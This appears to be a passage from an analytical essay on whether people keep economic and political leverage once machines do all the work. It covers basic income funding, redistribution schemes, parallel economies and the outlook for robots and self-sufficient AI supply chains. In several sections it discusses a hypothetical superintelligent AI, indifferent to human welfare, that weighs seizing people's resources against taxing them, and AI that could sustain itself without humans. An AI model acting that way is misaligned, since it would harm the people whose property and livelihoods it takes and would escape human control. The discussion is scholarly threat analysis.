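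Restrepo's argument also requires computing power and labour to be the only scarce resources. If farmland is scarce, the people in the zone have to compete for it with the rest of the economy. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. But not everyone owns land, and his result doesn't cover tenants. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive the market value of what they produce.

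The two models also differ in how much bargaining power a given wage represents. In Korinek and Suh's model, people may earn little and still be essential. In Restrepo's, what people earn is about what the owners would lose without them, and it becomes a negligible share of total income as the economy grows. He points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

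But his own figures suggest that such a world could be a long way off even after someone works out how to build AGI. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, as many as a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace it would take roughly 26 to 37 years from 2023 to match the brains of eight billion people, and labour could still earn up to half of all income then. This estimate is very rough, because AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain for the same job, and the computing power used to train the largest AI systems has doubled about every six months, much faster than total capacity has grown.

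### New models from 2026

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) explains how AI can raise wages while lowering labour's share of income. Both effects depend on how easily AI can replace human labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. More AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity is above 1. If physical capital earns a third of income, more AI still raises wages as long as the elasticity is below 3, so between 1 and 3 workers earn more but receive a smaller share of a larger total. In the paper's baseline, 10 per cent more AI lowers labour's share by about 1 per cent.

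*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which wages keep pace with output because people are needed to make AI. Workers who can only make final goods earn a constant share of output, and those who can also help to produce AI earn more as spending on it grows. In Restrepo's model, labour's share can vanish because machines do all the essential work, which would have to include making more computers and software. Whether wages keep pace with output therefore depends largely on how long AI production needs human engineers, and the 2026 paper's assumption would hold even if it needed only a few.

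In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect people who can check AI's work to remain scarce. The cost of having AI do a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. Even if AI can produce a thousand pages of engineering plans for a bridge in an afternoon, someone still has to make sure the bridge will stand. They argue that how much people can check limits the value of AI's output, and that much of the income will go to those who can check it and accept liability for mistakes.

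They do not think this arrangement is stable. Experts learn by doing junior work, which AI takes over first, so there will be fewer experts later. Those who remain help to train their own replacements when they write down what they know. Firms are also tempted to skip the checking, since they keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. For an actor that wants to do without the population, the argument's greater weakness is that a government might need thousands of trustworthy inspectors rather than millions.

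### Work that people want from people

Some buyers care whether a person did the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, where the audience pays to see human effort and a faster machine couldn't replace it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls such goods and services the "relational sector". He compares the shift in spending he forecasts, which Borretti quotes, to the earlier shift from farming to services. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Starbucks describes using AI where it can help staff to "deepen customer connection".

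Imas attributes some of this demand to status, because people want things that others cannot have. According to Buteau's summary of his work, he and Kristóf Madarász ran an experiment in which, in some versions, randomly excluding other people from a good roughly doubled what participants would pay for it. In another study, exclusivity raised bids for human-made art by 44 per cent. These experiments are evidence that the preference exists, but they cannot establish how much of its income a far richer society would spend on satisfying it.

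A commenter on Imas's essay objects to predicting how future owners will spend their money from how billionaires spend theirs today. The commenter compares this to predicting the budget of an American on $40,000 from that of a rich man in medieval England. The American has a car, a telephone and a washing machine rather than the servants a medieval lord kept. New products could attract future owners' money in the same way.

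Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it was not human, and treats a preference for people as a disadvantage for AI that enough computing power can overcome. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport or a parent's bedtime story, which people value because a person is involved.

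Patel, interviewing Imas and Philip Trammell, asks whether people serving other people could be a large part of an economy full of capable machines. The answer depends heavily on how many people own the machines. If 100,000 owners each employed 50 people, they would employ five million in total, about one person in 1,600. If a tenth of humanity owned the machines and each owner employed four people, there would be 3.2 billion jobs, close to the size of today's workforce.

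*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points to the same difficulty. If labour's share of income falls, most workers can no longer afford one another's human-made goods, and the remaining customers are rich people, and institutions that need a human to be accountable. Rich customers support jobs but give the workers little leverage because, as Borretti argues, nothing vital stops when those workers strike.

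Institutions could give people more leverage by requiring humans for some work, as when a court may sit only with a human judge. Korinek and Suh discuss such "nostalgic jobs", which a society reserves for people although machines could do them, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising. But reserving them may become hard to defend if machines prove to be much fairer judges, or hard to enforce if nobody can tell a robot priest from a human one.

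Reserving jobs for people could also become extremely expensive. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. In the scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive within 20 years, the government steps in after year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of what it could have produced. Owners who bore that cost would have a strong reason to seek the rule's repeal, so workers in reserved jobs would need enough political power to keep it.

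## The case that people's standing need not rest on being needed

Pensioners vote, own property and draw incomes in every modern democracy, although most of them have stopped working. The law protects young children and people with severe disabilities whether or not anyone expects to profit from them. If rights hold for people no employer needs, they might hold for everybody else once machines do the work. People might also live off property instead of wages, produce for one another, or have rulers who profit more from taxing them than from robbing them.

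### Votes and rights without work

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. They consider the objection that such companies could come to control much of the economy, and answer that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthiness. Governments could also tax the companies' assets and share out the proceeds. These taxes might do less damage than taxes do now, because high taxes lead some people to work less, while an AI may have no use for leisure.

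In a country of 50 million voters where 50,000 people owned the machines, the displaced would outvote the owners by about a thousand to one. But officials would still have to collect the tax, and someone would have to compel owners who refused to pay. Arbel and colleagues state that people will keep their political powers, but do not explain what would preserve those powers under a government that no longer needed anything from its voters.

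*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls this kind of trust a "democracy fallacy". It notes that states with free and fair elections can also have great inequalities of power, wealth and influence, and it calls the hope that democratic institutions could keep the technology companies in check "simply delusional". The point about inequality is correct, but it does not justify the conclusion. Those same states still pay pensions, so elections may stop a government from abandoning old people even if they fail to stop a company from becoming powerful.

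A better reply is that pensioners' rights may rest on other people's usefulness. Many pensioners have working children who would be furious if the state let their parents starve. Workers expect to grow old themselves, so they vote for pensions. A government that cheated pensioners might also have to fear riots. Even the Nazi regime officially halted its gassing of people with severe mental illness and other disabilities in 1941, partly because relatives and clergy protested, although doctors went on killing patients by other means.

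Full automation would weaken most of these supports at once. The pensioner's daughter could not strike, because she would have no job. People would still expect to grow old, but those counting on a state pension would have no more leverage than current pensioners. So the treatment of pensioners is good evidence that a society will look after a dependent minority with close ties to the people it needs, but much weaker evidence that it would look after a dependent majority.

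Pensioners with no family are a more informative case. They generally have the same legal rights as other pensioners, so rights do not closely track how useful each person's relatives are. General rules are simpler to administer, and a government that abandoned people without families would alarm everyone who might one day be alone. Habit also matters. A judge follows the law partly because she expects other judges and officials to follow it, and such expectations could outlast the original reasons for the law, perhaps by decades.

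But the law can also specify exactly whom it protects. Courts in slave societies enforced contracts between slave owners while denying enslaved people any secure property. Under coverture, an English legal doctrine that spread to the American colonies, much of a woman's property came under her husband's control when she married. Owners of machines could likewise keep reliable courts for disputes among themselves and shut everyone else out. Enslaved people and wives did essential work, however, so these cases also count against the idea that being needed is enough to secure rights.

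### What AI profits could pay for

A person with a large enough income from property has no need of wages. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI would have to become before its profits could support everybody, with no new jobs and no new taxes. His basic income is $1,000 a month for every American adult. That would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output. The budget balances when

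*B*/*Y* = Θ(1 − *c*)*R*

where *B*/*Y* is the basic income's share of output, *R* is the share of output that goes to the owners of automated capital, *c* is the fraction of that income lost to running costs, and Θ is the public's share of the rest, through taxes or ownership.

Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 per cent, roughly the effective rate of the American federal corporate tax. He assumes that machines can do a fixed 42 per cent of tasks. He bases *c* on an estimate of OpenAI's margins that puts costs at about 60 per cent of revenue. He concludes that AI must become five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, and by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Raising the public share to a third would lower the requirement to about three times.

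The headline figure cannot be right. After costs of 60 per cent, a public share of 14.5 per cent comes to 5.8 per cent of the owners' income. For that to equal 11 per cent of GDP, the owners' income would have to be 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible because it is only part of national income. At the same level of costs, the public would need a share of at least 27.5 per cent. A share of one third is possible, but only if the owners receive about 83 per cent of GDP, which leaves little for wages.

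Nayebi's model also represents better AI in a problematic way. Improvements in AI raise the weight of automated tasks in the economy instead of the output of each machine. He chose this approach because tasks in his model complement one another, so if each machine produced more, its products would become cheap and the owners' share would shrink. But his formula then implies that total output falls as AI improves. With equal quantities of capital and labour and his other figures, doubling AI's capability cuts output by nearly two thirds. The forecasts of when AI will reach the threshold therefore deserve very little confidence.

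The budget equation is still useful because it separates what a society could afford from what its owners would concede. If automation makes *R* very large, a moderate public share can pay for a modest basic income. But that share, Θ, is the outcome of a political struggle, and Nayebi takes it as given. In the earlier bargaining example, an actor with both productive and coercive sufficiency had to pay people only 15 out of an output of 300, or 5 per cent. It could easily have afforded 11 per cent, but it had no self-interested reason to pay that much.

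Nayebi also finds that a monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund, because a monopolist earns larger profits for the government to capture. Most of this advantage disappears once there are three to five firms. With a monopoly, however, the government would have to take the money from one extremely powerful company. He acknowledges that owners may keep or hide some of the profits. If they hid half, a nominal public share of one third would effectively be one sixth, which is too small to pay for his basic income at any level of capability.

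### Which claims would survive a change in power

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals by their effect on inequality. In their model, production requires both thinking, which people or AI can do, and physical capital, which includes computers and robots. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, software is plentiful and hardware limits growth. Hardware's share of income then tends to 100 per cent, while the shares of human work and AI software tend to zero. A policy can reduce inequality for long only if it targets hardware or the income from it.

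This counts against a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and bill for the use of their models. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens at the point of sale. A country with many users and no AI companies could collect it too. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check how many tokens each AI company had sold.

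Irwin and colleagues argue that citizens should get the tax passed while governments still have a reason to listen, because governments that depend on revenue from AI may stop caring what citizens want. This fits the conclusion from bargaining theory that people should make their demands before the machines are running. But to address the worry that the tax would discourage innovation, Irwin and colleagues also suggest that it could begin only when AI profits reach transformative levels. A legislature could then repeal the tax before anyone had paid it.

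The tax would also raise almost nothing from a self-sufficient actor. It applies only to final sales, and a company that runs its own models on its own computers buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues treat such companies as an unsolved problem and suggest that governments might track advanced chips. An elite whose machines supplied it directly, like Carvalho's palace households, would therefore pay least when everyone else most needed the revenue. While the tax lasted, a government could use the proceeds to buy assets for the public instead of spending them on yearly payments.

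Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives every person a claim on part of the income from capital. One version would require large firms to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Stock ownership in the United States is now extremely concentrated. On the Gini scale, which runs from zero (everyone has the same amount) to one (a single person has everything), income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded stock more than 0.9. People would have to be barred from selling the new holdings, because otherwise many would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

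A tax on capital that paid for a basic income could in theory produce the same incomes. But it would leave the capital with its present owners, who could hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. If output per person grew by 10 per cent a year and the basic income stayed at $12,000, it would fall from 11 per cent of output to about 1.6 per cent in twenty years. A fixed fraction of all capital income would keep pace without any further vote.

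Growiec and colleagues assume that a government willing to redistribute stays in office. If a hostile group took over the state, the proposals would differ mainly in how much the group would have to do to end them.

| Source of income | What people actually hold | How a hostile ruler could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | A legal right to a payment | Repeal the tax, or stop enforcing it |
| Tax on capital | A legal right to a payment | Repeal the tax, or freeze the payment while output grows |
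| Public fund | A claim on assets that the state manages | Replace the managers and divert the dividends |
| Individual shares that nobody can sell | A registered claim on each company's profits | Cancel the register, or move the companies' assets elsewhere |
| Land, generators and machines | The things themselves | Take them by force, one place at a time |

A public fund is a tempting target because one decree could redirect all of it. Individual shares are somewhat safer, since cancelling them would harm every citizen at once and give them all a reason to protest together. A cautious ruler would instead let the companies transfer their robots to a private affiliate, and dividends would shrink over several years with no obvious moment to resist. Shareholders with votes and access to the accounts would be better able to notice this than people who only received a payment.

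Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan in which states cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before they built anything. The plan would also let a government stop construction while it still could. Land taxes are also harder to evade, since land can't be moved to a tax haven, but natural resources earn a small share of income, which limits what these taxes could raise.

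None of these arrangements solves the commitment problem, because an actor too strong to resist could cancel any of them. Their value lies in making a seizure of power slower, more visible or more likely to unite people against it while resistance is still possible.

### An economy of the excluded

If the owners of the machines withdrew from the wider economy, everybody else might carry on without them. Bakers and barbers would still have reason to trade bread for haircuts. The machines could do both jobs more cheaply, but that would not matter to people who had nothing the owners wanted in exchange and so could not buy from them.

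Whether this would work depends on what the excluded people owned. Unlike a self-sufficient elite, they would have plenty of working hours but perhaps very little else. In the earlier two-industry example, 45 hours of work and 62.5 machine units a year supplied 100 units of consumer goods. Suppose the elite keeps most of the mines, and the others have only enough ore for 25 machine units a year. Making machines uses up 5 of these, and the remaining 20 are enough for 40 units of consumer goods. That takes 18 hours of work. People would have 40 per cent of the consumer goods they had before, and 60 per cent of their working time would go unused.

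Better AI would help them less than they might hope. A free model running on old computers might teach, diagnose illnesses, write software and find ways to get more from each tonne of ore. But AI that only saved labour would be of little use to people who already had more labour than they could employ. They would need land for food, a source of energy, and tools and the means to replace them. Chips would be especially hard to get, since very few plants can make advanced ones and the elite would probably keep those plants. A parallel economy could do without chips, but its technology would then be closer to that of the 1950s.

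Growiec and colleagues describe a similar division between people and AI systems that control their own wealth. As long as the AI respects human property, both sides can accumulate capital, and the human economy need not shrink even as its share of the total falls. As an invented example, suppose the two economies start at the same size, and the human one grows by 2 per cent a year while the automated one grows by 30 per cent. After twenty years, people are nearly 50 per cent richer, and their economy makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. It would make little practical difference to those people whether the other side consisted of AI systems or a few thousand families.

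The survey warns, however, that two economies on a finite planet may conflict over energy, land or minerals. The stronger side might then disregard people's property rights, take all the physical capital and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero. The danger would grow as the automated economy became larger relative to the human one, because it would have more uses for these resources and people would have a smaller share of the means to defend them.

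People could also lose their land without violence. In the earlier example, a data centre would pay 50 for a field that supports a rent of only 5 as farmland. A land tax of 20 per cent of what the field could earn would come to 10. The farmers could not pay that by farming, even if they owned the farm outright, so they would have to lease the land or sell it. They would be fine if they received enough from the tax revenue or the sale and could buy food with it. But a tax meant to share the gains from AI could break up a community trying to live apart from AI, so such a community would need an exemption for the land it used.

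The members of a parallel economy would also need permission to trade, build and generate power. An actor still bargaining with them would have a reason to refuse, because a working economy of their own would give them a better alternative to a deal. Once the actor no longer needed them, that reason would disappear, and it might leave them alone unless it wanted their resources or feared how they might use those resources.

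### When a stronger party would rather tax than seize

Even an actor that could take everything may do better by taking less. The economist Henry Thompson makes this argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) about an AI far more capable than any person. He assumes that the AI doesn't care about human welfare and wants a resource that people produce, such as zinc, which it can either buy or steal.

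As long as people can punish theft, the AI buys goods rather than stealing them. Their threat to punish is credible only if punishing a theft would harm them less than letting it pass, so they would tolerate small thefts. Thompson compares this to the crime every society tolerates because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. An actor that knew this could steal a little at a time, much like the state in Fearon's model that takes territory in small pieces.

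Thompson then considers an AI too strong for anyone to punish. If there are several such AIs, each controlling its own area, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so the local AI limits what it takes to avoid driving them away. If there is only one AI and nobody can escape, it still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything will produce less the following year. The economist Mancur Olson called this an "encompassing interest", meaning that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft gains from its subjects' prosperity.

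Let *S* be what the ruler gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it could collect every year as a tax. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of next year's income compared with a unit now. Taxing beats seizing when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the discounted loss from having poorer subjects, and the right side is the extra income from seizing everything today. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the ruler prefers to tax when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78, meaning that it values next year's income at 78 per cent or more of this year's.

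Thompson assumes throughout that *s* is smaller than *T*. That is reasonable when the income comes from people's willing work. But a ruler with capable machines could use them to work the land and equipment it had seized, which would raise *s*.

| Machines' ability to use what the ruler seizes | *S* | *T* | *s* | Lowest δ at which the ruler prefers to tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
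| Fair | 100 | 30 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Good | 100 | 30 | 40 | None |

In the last row, the ruler earns 40 a year from its machines after the seizure and could never have collected more than 30 in tax. Patience then makes seizure more attractive, because a patient ruler values the later years of higher income. Thompson concludes that full predation requires sanctions, exit and patience all to fail. His model also requires that people's work yield the ruler more than their resources would yield without them, and a sufficiently automated actor might not meet this condition.

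He offers comparative advantage as a reason to expect people to remain useful. But as with the ten-cent wage, comparative advantage guarantees only that people's work is worth something, not that it is worth more than the land and energy they need to live. The model leaves those costs out.

Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one opportunity to take anything, so the prospect of future tax revenue cannot restrain it. He adapts it from a study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If people produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal. Bandits who want more have to pay for goods in advance and wait while people make them. They will do so if the delayed trade is worth more to them than ignoring people. For example, if a trade is worth 25 on delivery and the bandits could otherwise earn 20 now, they will trade as long as they value later income at 80 per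 cent or more of the same income today. People are in effect threatening to strike, which would not work against an actor that could earn 30 by ignoring them.

People's ability to leave weakens in the same way. A rival state welcomes refugees because it can tax what they produce. If it has no use for their work, it may close its border, and people with nowhere to go cannot restrain their ruler by threatening to leave.

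Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm by accident, for instance through pollution. He argues that people could then pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the stronger their incentive to find a way. But a strong incentive does not give people anything to offer, and an AI that wanted nothing from them would be very hard to bribe. An actor that did not need people's work might also still need resources such as their land, which would make it dangerous. If it needed neither, it might well leave them alone.

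Parts of the model also apply to human elites while they still want what people produce. But human rulers may be less patient than a superintelligence, which Thompson expects to take a long view because it can make backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. A dictator with a one in four chance of losing power each year values next year's income at no more than 75 per cent of this year's, and so would seize everything even in the first row of the table. Automated security might make such a ruler feel safer and so show more restraint, provided that taxes still brought in more than seizure would.

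Subjects would not have much of a life under this kind of restraint. The ruler keeps them productive as a farmer looks after cattle, and Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education to the extent that these raised output.

### Morality and attachment

Real owners have parents, friends and consciences, and many rich people already give money to strangers who will never be useful to them. Thompson's AI, by contrast, puts no value on human welfare, and the elites in most of the bargaining models care only about their own income.

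After the twenty years of growth assumed above, owners could pay for the $12,000 basic income by giving up about a sixtieth of what they had, which would put them only slightly behind their rivals. In a very rich economy, even a mild preference that other people not starve might therefore be enough for owners to support them.

Attachment to particular people is probably stronger than general benevolence, but it covers fewer people. If an elite and its insiders numbered 10,000 and each cared about 50 outsiders, they would directly protect at most half a million people. Those people could plead for others they cared about, so protection might spread through families and friendships. It would be weakest for foreigners and for communities with no connection to any owner. Carvalho worries that rich households will stop meeting anyone outside their own circle. That worry is serious because the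 owners' children might have far fewer ties to outsiders than their parents.

A wish for a good reputation might help. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay addressed to people who expect to get rich from AI, asks them to give up the dream of owning a bigger moon than everyone else. It compares them with Saint Veronica, whom Christians have remembered for centuries because she offered Jesus a cloth. This was an ordinary kindness, but she did it at a moment that later generations kept thinking about. The essay suggests that people alive now may be at another such moment, and that a vast future population will examine how they behaved.

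This may well influence founders who already care about their place in history. It would mean less to an owner who expected to control what later generations read, or whose descendants would be the only people left to judge him.

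## How close machines are to running their own supply chain

An elite cannot use machines to do without the population while it still needs the population to build, power and repair the machines.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets a very demanding test of self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She asks whether an AI population could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to avoid shutting down, she explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would need robots to repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, build data centres and add new power sources.

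Cotra's test is stricter than an elite's sufficiency threshold because it allows no people at all and requires continued growth, whereas an elite can keep a few thousand loyal engineers and rely for years on stored chips and spare robots. The test is easier in one respect, because machines need no food, medicine, homes or companionship. But robots able to run mines and chip plants could presumably run farms too. An elite that controlled self-sufficient AI would therefore almost certainly have productive sufficiency, and might have reached it years earlier with its engineers' help.

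The test also depends on what machines already do, not only on what they could do. If AI could run the power grid but people still did the work, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time after the people died. Cotra does not expect this gap to last, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. A mining company may feel less urgency, but she says AI companies could take over slow suppliers.

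### Milestones with people still at work

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures progress by how far a sector's output would fall if nobody could work in it. She puts the fall at 100 per cent for every major sector, now and throughout history. Farmers have tractors and combine harvesters, but these would stand idle without people. A sector reaches what she calls "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100 per cent. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the computer play worse.

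An industry can be adequate without being self-sufficient. A chip industry that kept 5 per cent of its output without people would be adequate, but it would still shrink if its machines wore out faster than it replaced them, as in the input-output model.

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need, so automating production would mainly require deploying them widely and building enough robots.

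Another way to measure progress is to count the people the machines still need. Cotra thinks the difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal, because once the number was low enough, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers could do the remaining work. The difference also matters to an elite, which could recruit a thousand technicians as insiders but not a million. However, Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell how replaceable the last few workers are. An elite that dismissed them too soon would find out when something broke.

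### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

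Lee accepts Cotra's guess that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. They disagree about how few people AI could need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to handle odd jobs. She also describes a version in which the people have no special skills and wear cameras and earpieces so that AI can direct them. Lee agrees that such a society could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

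His main reason is that the tasks left for people would be scattered. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be there.

Consider a hypothetical supply chain with 50,000 sites, each needing one person present at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time workers (168 hours a week divided by about 40), so the supply chain would need about 210,000 people. If each site needed five different specialists at all times, the total would exceed a million. Raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 per cent would not reduce these numbers if the same people still had to be present. But if faults could wait a day or two, one person on call could cover twenty sites, and the 210,000 would fall to about 10,000. How long equipment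 can run without a human visit may therefore be a better measure of progress than the share of tasks that machines perform.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

Lee doubts that robots are close to matching the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control. Picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train robots on it. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers in addition to cameras.

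Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and some of the people who make them agree. Reuters journalists interviewed half a dozen executives and researchers for *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Khaleej Times, 2026), who said the robots had good hardware but lacked the intelligence for general-purpose work. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, has said that much of what the public sees is "dancing disguised as working". Denain and Rivière report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists a lack of dexterity among the reasons humanoids rarely do better than people.

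If robots' intelligence is the main problem, much depends on training data. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, the industry has about 500,000 hours of it and needs an estimated 100 million. Collecting it by steering robots remotely is slow. At a training centre in southern China, a novice needs about 300 attempts to get one usable movement out of a robot, and an experienced trainer needs 50.

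Training data can also be collected more cheaply, without a robot. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* describes companies that pay people about 20 yuan an hour to wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes. At that rate, wages for the missing 99.5 million hours would total about 2 billion yuan (roughly $280 million), a small sum for the AI industry. If this kind of data works well enough and the estimate of 100 million hours is roughly right, a data shortage is unlikely to delay robots for decades.

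Lee's objection about repairs is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most employers. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human attendants and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

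Durability also limits how many robots can be at work. Once production has been steady for long enough, the number in use is roughly yearly output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. Maintaining a fleet of 100 million takes 20 million replacements a year if each robot lasts five years, and 100 million if each lasts one. Making robots last five times as long would therefore enlarge the fleet as much as a fivefold increase in production. Little is known about how long current models would last in continuous factory work, because so few of them do it.

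Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the skills that people cannot easily write down. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly from textbooks and by trial and error.

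Her first answer is persuasive for chip plants, which cannot keep up with demand. It is weaker for the many small suppliers behind them, because nobody has much reason to automate one obscure process. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs. Training AI on tacit knowledge also requires the cooperation of the people who have it, and workers who understand what the recordings are for might demand a high price or leave out the important parts.

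### What humanoid robots do now

Estimates of how many humanoid robots exist vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That count excludes consumer and military models. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000, and Bank of America analysts put shipments at about 20,000.

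Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. The head of a Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 for China alone, but China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that the group did not disclose how it counted. Even the lower figure exceeds shipments for all of 2025.

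But few of these robots do useful factory work. The IFR found that research institutions and companies that wanted training data bought many of those sold in 2025. Carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers. Zhu Kai, who manages a large training centre in Beijing, told The Standard that China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that fewer than 5 per cent of them could do practical tasks on a production line. By his figures, that is fewer than 1,150 robots. Public money also accounts for much of the demand. cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer* reports that Chinese authorities spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related products in those six months, up from $62 million a year earlier.

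Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. Factories had 5 million of them in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). Most are fixed machines that do one job, such as assembly or sorting. Lee expects this kind of automation to spread, with people nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns, because it is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid. In that case, machines could do 99 per cent of the work and still be no closer to doing the last 1 per cent.

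Most of what is known about humanoid robots' performance comes from their makers. The brand manager of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said its humanoids were 30 to 50 per cent as productive as people, and only in certain tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). The company hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027. An analyst quoted in TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* thinks this could be enough for factories, because robots take no breaks or holidays.

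Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports one company's claim that its robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports another maker's claim of a 99.9 per cent success rate over 140 hours on a production line. A thousand robots working around the clock at the first robot's pace, with the second's success rate, would still fail nearly 7,000 times a day, and a person or machine would have to correct each failure.

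Robots have also done little work in such trials. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in 1,250 hours over eleven months, or about 26 hours a week, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. Agility Robotics claims 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, roughly what 33 full-time employees work in a year. The manager of a company that tests robots in Chinese garment factories told Xinhua that the robots could do individual processes well but could not yet run a whole production flow without people.

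### From software to mines

AI research is probably the link in the supply chain closest to running without people, because so much of it happens on computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, collects evidence for this in *Automating AI Research*. One measure, from METR, is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete half the time. It rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, though METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In another test, AI systems gave small language models further training and achieved about half the improvement that human experts had.

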